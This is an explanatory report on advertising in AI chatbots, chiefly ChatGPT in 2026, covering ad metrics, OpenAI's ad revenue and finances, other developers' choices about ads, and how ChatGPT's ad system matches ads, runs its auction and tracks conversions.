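# Advertising in AI chatbots: conversion tracking and the risk to product quality

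## What do advertisers buy when they advertise in a chatbot?

Companies that run AI chatbots sell advertisers space in or around the chatbot's replies. The best documented case is OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company began testing ads on February 9, 2026 with logged-in adults in the United States, and by August it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. The ads appear on the free plan and on a low-cost subscription called Go, but not on the more expensive plans.

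Suppose someone on the free plan asks which running shoes to buy for a first half marathon on a $150 budget, and ChatGPT replies by comparing a few pairs. That reply is the organic answer, which is what the chatbot writes for the user, not something an advertiser paid for. ChatGPT may also show pictures and prices of particular shoes. These look much like ads, but OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* says they are unpaid. ChatGPT picks them based on the user's request and context, along with data such as prices and product descriptions from merchants and other outside sources. It gives price more weight when the user states a budget.

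The ad appears below the chatbot's answer. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes the format as a box labeled as sponsored, with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a little text, an image and a link. A shoe retailer, for example, might win this spot in an automated auction that weighs relevance as well as money.

The retailer pays OpenAI to show an ad to a person who is choosing shoes at that moment. OpenAI chooses the ad using the topic of the chat, and past chats if the user's settings allow it. It doesn't share the conversation with the retailer, only totals such as the number of views or clicks. In exchange for seeing ads, the user gets a free answer and perhaps a good offer. Users who don't want ads can turn them off on the free plan, but they then get fewer free messages a day.

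### Impressions, clicks and conversions

An impression is one showing of an ad to one user. A click is a user following the ad's link. A conversion is the action the advertiser wants, here the purchase of a pair of shoes, though another business might want a sign-up or a sales inquiry. A conversion comes after an ad, but the ad may not have caused it.

The click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions. In the example in Google's *Clickthrough rate (CTR)*, 5 clicks from 100 impressions is a rate of 5%. The conversion rate is conversions divided by the clicks or other interactions that could have led to them. In the example in Google's *Conversion rate*, 50 conversions from 1,000 interactions is a rate of 5%.

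Advertisers express cost in three ways. CPM is the cost per thousand impressions (the M is for *mille*, Latin for thousand), and CPC is the cost per click. CPA is the cost per action, which Google's *Cost per action* defines as marketing cost divided by the number of actions. The table applies all of this to a month of shoe ads, using invented numbers.

| Measure | Calculation | Shoe retailer (invented) |
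|---|---|---|
| Impressions | count | 100,000 |
| Clicks | count | 800 |
| Click-through rate | clicks ÷ impressions | 0.8% |
| Spend | total bill | $3,200 |
| CPM | spend ÷ impressions × 1,000 | $32 |
| CPC | spend ÷ clicks | $4 |
| Conversions | purchases | 40 |
| Conversion rate | conversions ÷ clicks | 5% |
| CPA | spend ÷ conversions | $80 |

These figures are at least plausible for ChatGPT. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Ad CTR Topped 1% In 4 Markets, Not In The U.S.*, reported panel data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb in which the click-through rate was above 1% in four markets but below 1% in the United States. OpenAI recommends that advertisers who pay by the click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5, but Osmundson (2026), in *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads, Advertisers Still Don't Know What 'Good' Looks Like*, found that they pay between $3 and $22 per click. At $22 and the same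 conversion rate, the retailer would spend $440 on ads for every pair it sold.

OpenAI bills advertisers per thousand impressions (CPM) or per click (CPC). OpenAI's *Billing & Payment* rules out billing per conversion, even in conversion-optimized campaigns, where the system shows ads to the users and at the moments it predicts are most likely to produce one. The cost per conversion (CPA) is therefore a statistic and not a price, and OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns* leaves advertisers to calculate it by dividing their spending by the number of conversions.

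Who loses money on an ad that fails depends on how the retailer pays. When the retailer pays per impression, it pays for the 99,200 showings in the table that nobody clicked. When it pays per click, OpenAI earns nothing from those showings, so it has a reason to choose ads that people will click. Either way, the retailer bears the risk that a click does not lead to a sale.

That risk is large enough to determine whether the campaign is worth running. If the retailer earns $60 on each pair before advertising costs, a CPA of $80 means a loss of $800 over the month. If 10% of the clicks had led to purchases instead of 5%, the retailer would have sold 80 pairs at a CPA of $40 and made $1,600. The impressions, the clicks and the bill from OpenAI are the same in both cases, so an advertiser who sees only clicks cannot tell a profitable campaign from an unprofitable one. Osmundson (2026), in *ChatGPT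 Ads Are Growing Fast*, advises advertisers to base decisions on qualified leads and sales because cheap clicks can mislead. To see those sales in the ad platform's reports, advertisers need conversion tracking, which means reporting purchases to the platform and matching them to earlier ad views or clicks. Better measurement was among the most frequent requests from advertisers in the ChatGPT pilot, according to OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026).

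### Where the revenue comes from

For the company that runs the chatbot, all these campaigns add up to a product of four numbers:

*revenue = active users × conversations per user × ads per conversation × price per ad*

In another invented example, 100 million users are eligible to see ads, each has 20 conversations a month, every second conversation shows one ad, and advertisers pay 3 cents per ad (a CPM of $30). Those users have 2 billion conversations a month, which produce 1 billion impressions and $30 million in revenue. Because the factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles revenue, and raising any two by 10% each raises it by 21%.

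Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes enough figures to check the arithmetic on a real business. For the second quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported 14% more ad impressions than a year earlier and a 12% higher average price per ad. Together, these imply revenue growth of just under 28%, which matches the reported 28% rise to $60.8 billion. Daily users grew by only 3%, so the average user saw roughly 11% more ads. People may have spent longer in the apps, seen more ads per minute, or both, but these totals do not separate the two. The next quarter was similar. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026) reports 10% more impressions, 14% higher prices and 26% more ad revenue.

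A chatbot company can try to raise all four factors, but its users will notice some of the attempts much more than others.

A chatbot company can show ads to more users by selling ads in new countries, as OpenAI did during 2026. Users elsewhere notice no change, though subscribers would notice if the company put ads on a subscription that had none. The company can also increase conversations per user by making the chatbot more useful or better at keeping people talking, and users may find these hard to tell apart. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT.

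Ad load is the industry's term for the number of ads a user sees per session, page or conversation. In a chatbot, it is measured as ads per conversation. Users notice it sooner than any other factor, and it is probably the easiest one for the company to change.

Unlike the other factors, the price per ad is invisible to users. The company can raise it without changing how the screen looks, by bringing more bidders into the auction, matching ads more closely to conversations, or showing advertisers that the ads lead to sales. It can also raise the price by making each ad harder to miss, but users will notice that.

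The formula doesn't show that its factors affect each other. If more ads per conversation drive people away, the first two factors fall while the third rises.

### Beside the answer, inside it, or behind it

OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) describes shoppers explaining what they need, refining it and comparing options while they are still deciding. A search query, by contrast, states a want in a few words, and a social feed reaches people who may not want anything in particular. Search and display advertising rely on fixed slots, but a chatbot's reply has none, as *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) points out, so an ad could in principle go anywhere in the advice.

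The retailer's box under the shoe advice is an ad beside the answer. The retailer buys a place next to a recommendation that it did not influence. OpenAI calls this separation "answer independence", and in January 2026, before the first ad ran, it promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and would always be separate and clearly labeled. The box could also be interactive. The same announcement included a mock-up of a chat about a trip to Santa Fe, with a sponsored listing for desert cottages and a field where the user could ask questions about the listing.

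An ad inside the answer puts the retailer into the text that the user came to read. In one research version, described in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026), the model must answer in exactly three sentences, name the advertiser exactly once, and connect the answer and the ad "very naturally" instead of appending the ad at the end. In the shoe case, a sentence about cushioning might go on to mention the retailer's current sale. Advertisers could aim such ads at particular passages. A travel plan has one passage that suits an airline and another that suits a hotel, and *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* notes that an advertiser bidding on the whole reply cannot choose between them. The same paper also raises the drawback that readers may not recognize a subtly blended ad.

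*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how an ad's position affects readers' preferences. For 258 conversations, the researchers kept the answer and the core ad message fixed and put the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it, or after it. Annotators compared these versions in pairs, with and without a sponsorship label on the ad, and made 18,576 judgments in all. Positions that made the ad more visible tended to be less popular overall, so what advertisers want conflicts with what readers want. When the ad was labeled, preferences shifted toward the end of the reply, close to where ChatGPT's ads now appear. The annotators were reading rather than shopping, and the only question about clicks was which ad they would choose if forced to click one.

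A paid recommendation may not contain a separate ad. The shoe company pays, and the chatbot ranks its shoe first or describes it a little more warmly. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) makes the same distinction in the research literature, between designs that place an ad as a unit somewhere in a response and designs that bias the entire response toward advertisers' interests. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is a technique in which a model looks up documents before it answers.) One design of the second kind is an auction in which several parties bid on the probabilities of the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the system combines their bids to write the reply. A label does little good in such designs because no particular sentence is the ad.

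American regulators considered the possibility of paid recommendations early on. In *The Luring Test*, Atleson, a lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, wrote that people should know if an AI product is steering them to a seller or product "because of a commercial relationship." In an October 2026 version of its shopping help page, OpenAI wrote that product results were not ads and that no OpenAI partnership influenced them. The November version still includes the first statement but omits the second. The omitted statement covered this kind of payment, but its removal is weak evidence that ChatGPT selects products any differently.

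### The claim about measurement

The prediction is that better measurement makes ads more valuable, which gives chatbot companies a stronger incentive to show more ads and more intrusive ones. This is one route to what the writer Cory Doctorow calls enshittification, the decline of online platforms as their owners extract more profit.

Asad Awan, who works on advertising at OpenAI, told the trade publication AdExchanger that paying by the click would help prove the return on ChatGPT ads and encourage advertisers to keep buying them. Conversions matter even more than clicks. If a shoe retailer earns $60 per pair and 5% of clicks lead to a sale, each click is worth $3 to it. If OpenAI can use purchase data to find users who buy twice as often, each click is worth $6, and the retailer can afford to bid more.

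A higher ad price gives the company more reason to show more ads. In the invented example, one additional ad in every ten conversations brings in $6 million a month at 3 cents an ad and $12 million at 6 cents, but annoys users equally at either price. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that advertisers are unlikely to stay content with a clearly labeled box when ChatGPT's strength is its personal engagement with the user, and that this opens the way to ads within the answer. That is a guess about what advertisers will ask for, and a company can refuse them.

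OpenAI says measurement benefits users because stronger signals help it show more relevant ads and judge its systems by real outcomes rather than impressions alone. Users could also see fewer ads, because when the price per ad doubles, a company can earn the same $30 million from half as many. Whether it would show fewer depends on whether it wants a particular sum or as much as it can get, and on how many users would leave if it showed more.

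## Why are chatbot developers adding advertising to subscriptions?

OpenAI spends much more than it earns from its customers, and most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports just over 100 million paying subscribers among about 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one in twelve. The other 1.1 billion or so cost OpenAI money each time they ask a question.

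An extra page view costs a social network almost nothing, but a chatbot has to compute each new answer on expensive chips, and longer answers cost more. Without ads, the developer loses the full cost of every conversation with a free user. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that every second conversation shows one ad at 3 cents, so that ads bring in an average of 1.5 cents per conversation. The developer then earns half a cent on a conversation that costs 1 cent to serve, but still loses 3.5 cents on one that costs 5 cents.

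Subscription revenue grows when more people pay or when subscribers pay more. The number of people paying OpenAI has grown, though a little less than the headline suggests. OpenAI reported 50 million subscribers in February, excluding business plans, which are included in the December total of 100 million. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item, gives 9 million business users for February. If the two totals count business users in the same way, the number of payers rose 70%, from about 59 million to 100 million, rather than doubling. Weekly users rose from 900 million to 1.2 billion in the same months, so the paying share rose from under 7% to just over 8%, but OpenAI also gained about 260 million users who pay nothing.

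### OpenAI's finances

OpenAI is a private company, so most of what the public knows about its accounts comes from leaks. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the last quarter. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (虎嗅网, 2026), from a Chinese business news site, puts the third-quarter revenue of its rival Anthropic at about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's, which makes OpenAI's about $10 billion. By these figures, OpenAI spent roughly $2.35 for every dollar it took in. The same article says OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027.

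Free users do not account for all of this. OpenAI also pays for data centers and for training new models, and it does not publish how much the free plan costs.

Until recently, OpenAI could answer that its revenue was growing quickly. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on anonymous sources, that OpenAI ended November with a revenue run rate (recent revenue extended over a year) of about $50 billion. That was about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's internal target. Revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters. The sources partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2.

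OpenAI replied that it was becoming "increasingly diversified" and that its advertising was "scaling rapidly." A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it is not about to run out of money. But it is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round and plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, so it has to convince investors that growth will return.

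OpenAI announced ads in January, when revenue was still climbing fast, so the slowdown cannot explain why it started selling them. But the slowdown does make ads more important. Customers who pay for the best model can leave when a rival releases a better one, as some programmers did in November. Ad revenue depends more on how many people use the free product, and those people may not notice which company's model is better for many everyday questions.

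### From last resort to launch

At Harvard in May 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as a "last resort" for the business. By June 2025 he was saying on OpenAI's podcast that he was not totally against ads, though he thought changing the model's answers for whoever paid more would destroy users' trust. In January 2026 OpenAI announced the ad test that began on February 9.

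Altman's phrase left room for ads if other revenue fell short of costs, and by 2026 that revenue was falling short by tens of billions of dollars a year.

At first only large advertisers could take part. They had to spend at least $50,000 and could pay only by the impression, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform*. In May OpenAI dropped the minimum, added payment by the click, and released Ads Manager, a tool that lets businesses set up and run campaigns without a salesperson. This brought in small companies. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (August 31, 2026) reported tens of thousands of advertisers and described small and medium-sized businesses as a "material share" of the business. Later that year, when the ads had expanded to 83 countries, OpenAI had more than 100,000 advertisers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More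 Countries*.

Revenue grew along with them. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave the last two figures at an industry event in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

| Point in 2026 | Ad revenue, annualized | The same pace per week |
|---|---|---|
| March, six weeks after launch | about $100 million | $2 million |
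| August 31 | $1 billion | $19 million |
| Before the holidays | $2 billion | $38 million |
| After Cyber Monday (November 30) | $3 billion | $58 million |

Axios, citing Reuters, describes the March figure differently, as more than $100 million that OpenAI had "banked" in six weeks. That is hard to believe, because it implies a pace of almost $870 million a year in March and hardly any growth by the end of August, even though OpenAI had opened the system to small businesses and dozens of countries in the meantime. An annualized $100 million fits the later figures much better.

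These sums show that advertisers are spending, but they don't show whether the ads work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) points out that several advertising agencies complained on LinkedIn about getting no results from ChatGPT ads only days before OpenAI announced its first billion. A company may buy ads on a new platform for a few months just to test whether they work.

Battelle (2026), who wrote a history of Google's rise, was amused by the announcement and called it "thirsty" in *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*. He thinks OpenAI hopes to repeat Google's rise, but he doubts that the two cases are alike. He also remarks that a billion dollars impresses the technology industry less than it used to.

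### Why $3 billion is not a year's revenue

Retailers raise their ad budgets for Cyber Monday, one of the busiest days of the year for online shopping. Suppose OpenAI earns $38 million from ads in an ordinary week and $58 million in the week of Cyber Monday. Multiplying the busy week's revenue by 52 gives a run rate of about $3 billion. But if the other 51 weeks are ordinary, the year's revenue is about $2 billion, because the busy week adds only $20 million.

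Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the increase from $2 billion to $3 billion is seasonal. The business had already doubled between the end of August and the start of the holidays, so some of the increase probably reflects new advertisers and new countries and will last. Forlini notes that a run rate can be extrapolated from a quarter, a month or even a single day, and that OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates its run rate. The ad figures for January and February, when retailers usually cut back, will be better evidence of how much is seasonal than the December figure.

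Even without a seasonal peak, a growing company's run rate is higher than its revenue for the year, because the run rate excludes earlier months, when revenue was lower. OpenAI as a whole has a run rate of $50 billion and expects revenue of about $35 billion for 2026.

OpenAI's first advertising target was $2.5 billion in 2026, according to Axios. The company has almost certainly missed it, unless it meant a run rate at the end of the year. Although the run rate is now $3 billion, the total for the year will be a little under $1 billion if ad revenue rose steadily between the dates in the table and stays at its post-Cyber Monday pace through December. Even on the very generous assumption that revenue jumped to each new level immediately after the previous date, the total would be only about $1.3 billion.

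Ads also remain a small part of the company. At $3 billion, they make up about 6% of its total run rate and would cover one-fifteenth of the cash it expects to use this year.

### What $100 billion would take

OpenAI's longer-term target is $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030. Meta took 17 years to reach that level, according to AdExchanger. The revenue OpenAI would need per user depends on how many people use ChatGPT by then, so the table shows the amount for three possible numbers of users.

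| Weekly users in 2030 (assumed) | Ad revenue per user per year |
|---|---|
| 1.2 billion, as now | $83 |
| 2 billion | $50 |
| 3 billion | $33 |

At the $3 billion pace, OpenAI earns $2.50 per weekly user per year. It would have to earn 13 times as much per user even with 3 billion users, and 33 times as much if the number of users stayed the same. User growth has already been slower than the company planned. Hess (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* at the end of July that ChatGPT was about to reach a billion weekly users, a goal OpenAI had set for the end of 2025.

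Meta's ad business shows that such sums are possible. It took in $60.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and about 3.6 billion people use Meta's apps on a given day. That is about $17 per daily user per quarter, or close to $70 a year. ChatGPT would have to earn nearly as much per weekly user, and many of those users open it far less often than people open Instagram.

In the middle case, 2 billion users bring in $50 each per year. If an ad brings in 3 cents, each user has to see almost 1,700 ads a year, or 32 a week. In July 2025, OpenAI researchers counted about 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, or about 26 per user. People may send more by 2030, but at that rate an ad under every answer would not be enough.

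OpenAI could not sensibly put an ad under every answer anyway. Dave Dugan, its head of global ads solutions, told AdExchanger that about 20% of questions have direct commercial intent. That is about five questions a week for the average user. If OpenAI showed one ad under each of them, each ad would have to bring in 18 or 19 cents. That is a CPM of about $185, roughly six times the price in the example.

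So OpenAI needs some combination of much heavier use, more ads and higher ad prices. Dugan has already pointed to a way to sell more ads, which is to show them to people who aren't shopping yet but whose questions suggest they may be soon, such as someone asking when to visit the Alps with the family. Higher ad prices would depend largely on conversion tracking.

Axios cites a projection by the research firm eMarketer that AI search will take 13.6% of US search advertising in 2029, up from 0.7%. That is fast growth, but OpenAI would have to compete with Google and Microsoft for this revenue, and more than 86% of US search advertising would still go to ordinary search.

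### What other developers have chosen

Google, Microsoft and Meta sold ads long before they had chatbots, which gives them choices that OpenAI lacks. Google began placing ads in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, in 2024, and in 2025 it started testing them in AI Mode, which turns search into a conversation. People who search on Google expect ads. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said there were no plans for ads in the Gemini app, Google's direct rival to ChatGPT. That statement leaves room for ads later, and Google can afford to wait because search revenue covers its costs. Digiday's *As ChatGPT’s growth slows, ads look like the next risky move* warns that users who leave ChatGPT for Gemini to avoid ads may eventually see them there too.

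Microsoft started earlier than either of them, putting ads into Bing's chatbot in 2023, within weeks of launching it. The chatbot's successor, Copilot, also has ads, which appear below the answer.

Meta can profit from AI chats without placing ads in them. In December 2025 it began using people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking may later see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or politics this way, and it initially excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Users have less to object to because the chat looks the same, but Meta still gains when they tell the assistant more about themselves.

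xAI, the developer of Grok, is closer to OpenAI's position, with large computing bills and a smaller ad business, on the social network X. In August 2025 its owner, Elon Musk, told advertisers that he wanted to place ads in Grok's answers and suggestions, and he was open about the purpose, which was to pay for the chips. An ad for the solution to a user's problem, he argued, would be ideal at the moment the user is trying to solve it.

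Perplexity, a startup whose chatbot answers questions from web sources, began showing sponsored follow-up questions beside its answers in November 2024. In February 2026 its executives said they were phasing ads out because users who see ads may start to doubt the answers, and people pay Perplexity for accuracy. The company was giving up very little money, so its decision is weaker evidence that ads are bad for a chatbot than dropping a successful ad business would be.

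### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic ruled out ads in Claude on February 4, 2026, five days before OpenAI's test began. Its statement, *Claude is a space to think*, excluded sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements that users had not asked for. It argued that ads would be out of place in a chatbot because people bring personal matters and difficult work to it. It also argued that if someone mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant with advertisers has a reason to consider whether the conversation could lead to a sale, as well as what the causes might be. Anthropic then ran commercials around the Super Bowl that mocked chatbots for slipping sales pitches into their advice.

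Altman called the commercials dishonest because OpenAI had promised never to run ads of that kind. He added that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI wants to bring AI to billions of people who cannot pay for subscriptions.

This has some merit, because refusing ads costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for its models, and it has far fewer free users to support. Its third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, so it would gain little from a business the size of ChatGPT Ads and would lose a selling point.

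Anthropic went public in November 2026, raising $81 billion. The listing gave it many new owners who may care more about profit than about a promise made in February. The February statement also left room for a change, saying that Anthropic would be open about its reasons if it ever needed to revisit its approach. There is no sign yet that it has changed its approach. Forlini and Landymore, who both wrote about the company two weeks after the listing, report no change, but their articles are mainly about OpenAI and so are weak evidence. The promise will be harder to keep if Anthropic's growth in sales to businesses slows, as OpenAI's has.

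### Who pays, and whom the company serves

OpenAI's executives present ads as a way to give more people better tools. Dugan told AdExchanger that ads "subsidize those experiences" for users on the free and cheaper plans, and that this ties the ads directly to the company's mission. This argument is reasonable. A company that earns nothing from free users has to treat them as a cost or as potential subscribers, and it will want to limit their use. If each conversation brings in some money, the company can afford to offer more messages or a better model. This matters most to people for whom $20 a month, the US price of the Plus subscription when ads launched, is a lot of money.

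The subsidy is still small, though. Spread over the 1.1 billion people who do not pay, $3 billion a year comes to about 23 cents a month each. Investors and paying customers still cover most of the cost of the free plan. Advertisers pay most to reach people with money to spend, so the users who most need free access will bring in the least revenue.

The case against ads is that they give the company a second customer, the advertiser, who wants the user to buy something, while a subscriber pays for useful answers. In the shoe example, the most useful answer might be that last year's shoes are good for another 200 miles, and no retailer will pay to appear under that answer. Digiday worries that users will begin to wonder whether an answer is helpful or is steering them toward whoever paid, and that this suspicion will be hard to remove.

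In early 2026, monthly downloads of ChatGPT had been flat since September, and users on Reddit were threatening to switch at the first ad. Nate Elliott, an analyst at eMarketer, told Digiday at the time that most Americans use AI casually or not at all and could move to Gemini or Claude tomorrow. ChatGPT has gained about 300 million weekly users since February, so there was no mass departure, but the totals don't show whether it would have gained more without ads.

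The interests of users and advertisers overlap a good deal, because advertisers want an audience and a chatbot that gives bad advice will lose its audience to a competitor. However, users can only leave over problems they notice, and they will notice a page full of ads but probably not a recommendation that is slightly worse than it could have been. Subscriptions have problems too, since a company that relies on them gains by making the free version frustrating and the paid version hard to cancel.

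Advertisers' influence inside OpenAI will probably depend on how much they pay. One Plus subscriber, at $20 a month, now brings in as much as the ads shown to almost 90 non-paying users. If OpenAI earned $50 a year in ads from each user, as in the middle case for 2030, the ads shown to fewer than five users would bring in as much as one subscriber.

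## How does a chatbot choose an ad and learn that it led to a purchase?

When the runner asks ChatGPT about shoes for a half marathon, one system writes the answer and another looks for an ad to put below it. OpenAI described the second system in the post *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*, which its *Engineering* page dates to October 21, 2026. (An ad stack is the set of programs that choose, price and deliver ads.) EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarized the design a day later. OpenAI covers tracking in its instructions to advertisers, which are specific because programmers have to write code from them.

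### From the conversation to a shortlist

OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts that it believes belong to people under 18, using a predicted age where it has one. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it also assesses whether each conversation is suitable, to keep ads away from emotionally vulnerable users and sensitive subjects. For example, ads can appear with a question about shoes, but presumably not with one about chest pain on long runs.

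For the shoe question, the system turns the conversation into embeddings and search queries, which might include "beginner running shoes under $150". An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts about similar things get similar numbers. An ad for "cushioned trainers for long distances" can therefore match a question about a half marathon even if they share no words. Comparing the conversation with every ad from more than 100,000 advertisers would take too long, so OpenAI uses approximate-neighbor indexes, which quickly find most of the closest ads but can miss a few.

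The retailer can influence this matching but can't control it. The system uses the ad's headline and text, the page it links to, and "context hints", in which the retailer describes the conversations, topics or keywords that suit its products. OpenAI warns that the hints are not exact-match keywords and don't guarantee that the ad will appear in any particular conversation. A search advertiser on Google can bid on the words "half marathon shoes", but in ChatGPT the retailer can only suggest "people training for their first long race", and OpenAI determines which conversations match.

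Advertisers are still learning how to write for such a system. Benji Shomair, a vice president at OpenAI, said in The AI Ad Economy's *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions* (2026) that companies that just reused their search ads were not getting the best results, and that supplying many variations of an ad helped. He gave no figures, but variations should help if the system matches ads by meaning, because each one gives it something else to match.

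The system can also use a person's past chats and past interactions with ads, according to OpenAI's launch rules, which Battelle (2026) quotes in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*. For example, a runner who asked about mountain races last month might see an ad for trail shoes.

A language model then interprets the chat and nominates candidates from the ads. OpenAI has post-trained this model, meaning that it trained the model further for a particular job after its general training. A model is useful here because people change direction mid-conversation. The runner may mention in the fourth message that the shoes are a present for a brother, or that they bought a pair yesterday and want to know how to break them in. The words "running shoes" appear in all of these chats, but an ad for running shoes suits only some of them.

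The candidate ads go through separate checks for eligibility, relevance and engagement. Other filters apply the retailer's targeting choices and OpenAI's policies, remove duplicates, and manage budgets and pacing. Pacing spreads a campaign's money over time, so that a retailer with $100 a day doesn't spend it all in the morning. Some advertisers can also list negative phrases to keep their ads out of conversations that don't suit the brand.

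### The auction

The remaining ads compete in what OpenAI calls a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In an ordinary second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If two companies bid $50 and $40 per thousand impressions, the first wins and pays $40. Because the winner's own bid doesn't set the price, bidders have less reason to bid below what an ad is worth to them.

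Relevance weighting changes both the winner and the price. In the usual form of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance weight, and the highest score wins. The winner pays just enough to match the score of the runner-up:

*price = runner-up's bid × runner-up's relevance ÷ winner's relevance*

Suppose a maker of sports drinks bids $50 per thousand impressions with a relevance of 0.6, and the shoe retailer bids $40 with a relevance of 1. The scores are 30 and 40, so the retailer wins and pays $30 per thousand impressions. The drinks company would have to bid more than $66.67 to win.

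OpenAI has not published its formula or its weights, so its auction may differ in detail. It says it aims to maximize value for both advertisers and users, but a system with one spot can't do both when the most relevant ad is not the one that pays best. In the example, an auction without weights would have sold the spot to the drinks company for $40, so OpenAI gives up $10 per thousand impressions to show the more relevant ad. It could change the weights to give up more or less, and nobody outside the company would know.

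Under the launch rules that Battelle quotes, if there are several advertisers, OpenAI will first show the one "most relevant to your chat". The rules don't mention money. They are compatible with an auction only if relevance partly depends on bids, or if the rule was simplified for users.

According to EconoTimes, an auction tool, not the language model, determines an ad's placement and price. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes the model as an "orchestrator" that interprets what the user wants over several messages, runs auctions and serves the ads. These accounts can both be true if the model starts the auction and then uses the placement and price that the tool returns.

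Other companies can bring advertisers to the auction but can't decide who wins. Many websites sell ads through real-time bidding, in which the site sends information about each visitor to outside companies, whose software returns bids in a fraction of a second. Shomair told The AI Ad Economy that ChatGPT has no real-time bidding. Partners such as Criteo, Kargo and Pacvue supply budgets, bids and ads, and OpenAI makes every delivery decision. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports a similar arrangement with two more ad-technology companies.

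Awan explained in the same interview that somebody has to match ads to the conversation, which OpenAI doesn't share. This protects the runner's privacy, because an outside bidder would need to know what the runner had asked. It also means advertisers depend on OpenAI to predict the results, run the auction and count the sales. They can get a second count from measurement companies such as AppsFlyer and Triple Whale, and OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced more such partners.

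### What is separate from the answer

According to EconoTimes, the advertising services, models and code are separate from the system that writes the reply. If the ad system is slow or breaks down, the runner still gets the answer on time. A final check drops any ad that arrives too late or that the system classifies as inappropriate.

TechInformed found the same claim in OpenAI's user help pages, which say that ads run on separate systems from the chat model. In May, Awan told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model", Axios reported. All of these statements come from OpenAI. The claim about timing is the easiest for outsiders to test, because if answers had to wait for an auction, a slow auction would sometimes delay the answer.

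The ad system uses information from the conversation to find a relevant ad. Answer independence requires that no information flow from the auction or the sales reports into the reply. OpenAI's documents describe no such flow, but keeping the systems separate when the chatbot answers is little evidence of how the company will train its next answering model.

The advertiser supplies the ad, but a language model separate from the one that answers the user writes a neutral introduction for each placement. Readers may not notice that this introduction is neither part of the chatbot's answer nor written by the retailer, so it is important that it stays neutral. "Here is a sponsored listing for running shoes" would be harmless, but "these could be a good fit for your race" would sound like advice.

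Ads can also appear without a written answer. In October, OpenAI said it would begin testing larger visual ads in the United States that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. It said the ads would have clear labels and stay separate from the image.

### From the click to the sale

The runner clicks the ad, looks at the shoes and leaves. Three days later they come back to the retailer's site without going through ChatGPT and buy a pair. OpenAI can't see this purchase unless the retailer reports it.

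The simplest way to report the purchase is with a pixel, a piece of JavaScript on the retailer's pages. The name comes from the invisible one-pixel images that used to do the same job. When the runner arrives from the ad, the pixel picks up an identifier from OpenAI called *oppref*. It also stores a reference to the browser, called *obref*, in a cookie, a small file that a website keeps on a visitor's device. When the runner pays, the pixel reports the order, and OpenAI can use the identifiers to connect the order to the ad.

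A pixel depends on the buyer's browser, so it can fail to connect a purchase to an ad if the runner blocks tracking code, deletes cookies, or clicks on a phone and buys on a laptop. OpenAI's *Conversions API* describes a second channel, in which the retailer's own server sends the report. OpenAI calls this channel more reliable than the pixel alone, since the server has a record of the order regardless of what happens in the browser. It takes more work because the retailer has to save *oppref* and attach it to the order, whereas the pixel captures the identifier automatically.

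Many retailers will use both channels, so OpenAI may receive two reports of the same shoe purchase. The retailer gives both reports the same event number so that OpenAI can discard the duplicate. If a retailer's mistake caused every sale to be counted twice, the 40 purchases in the earlier table would become 80, and the ad cost per sale would appear to be $40 instead of $80.

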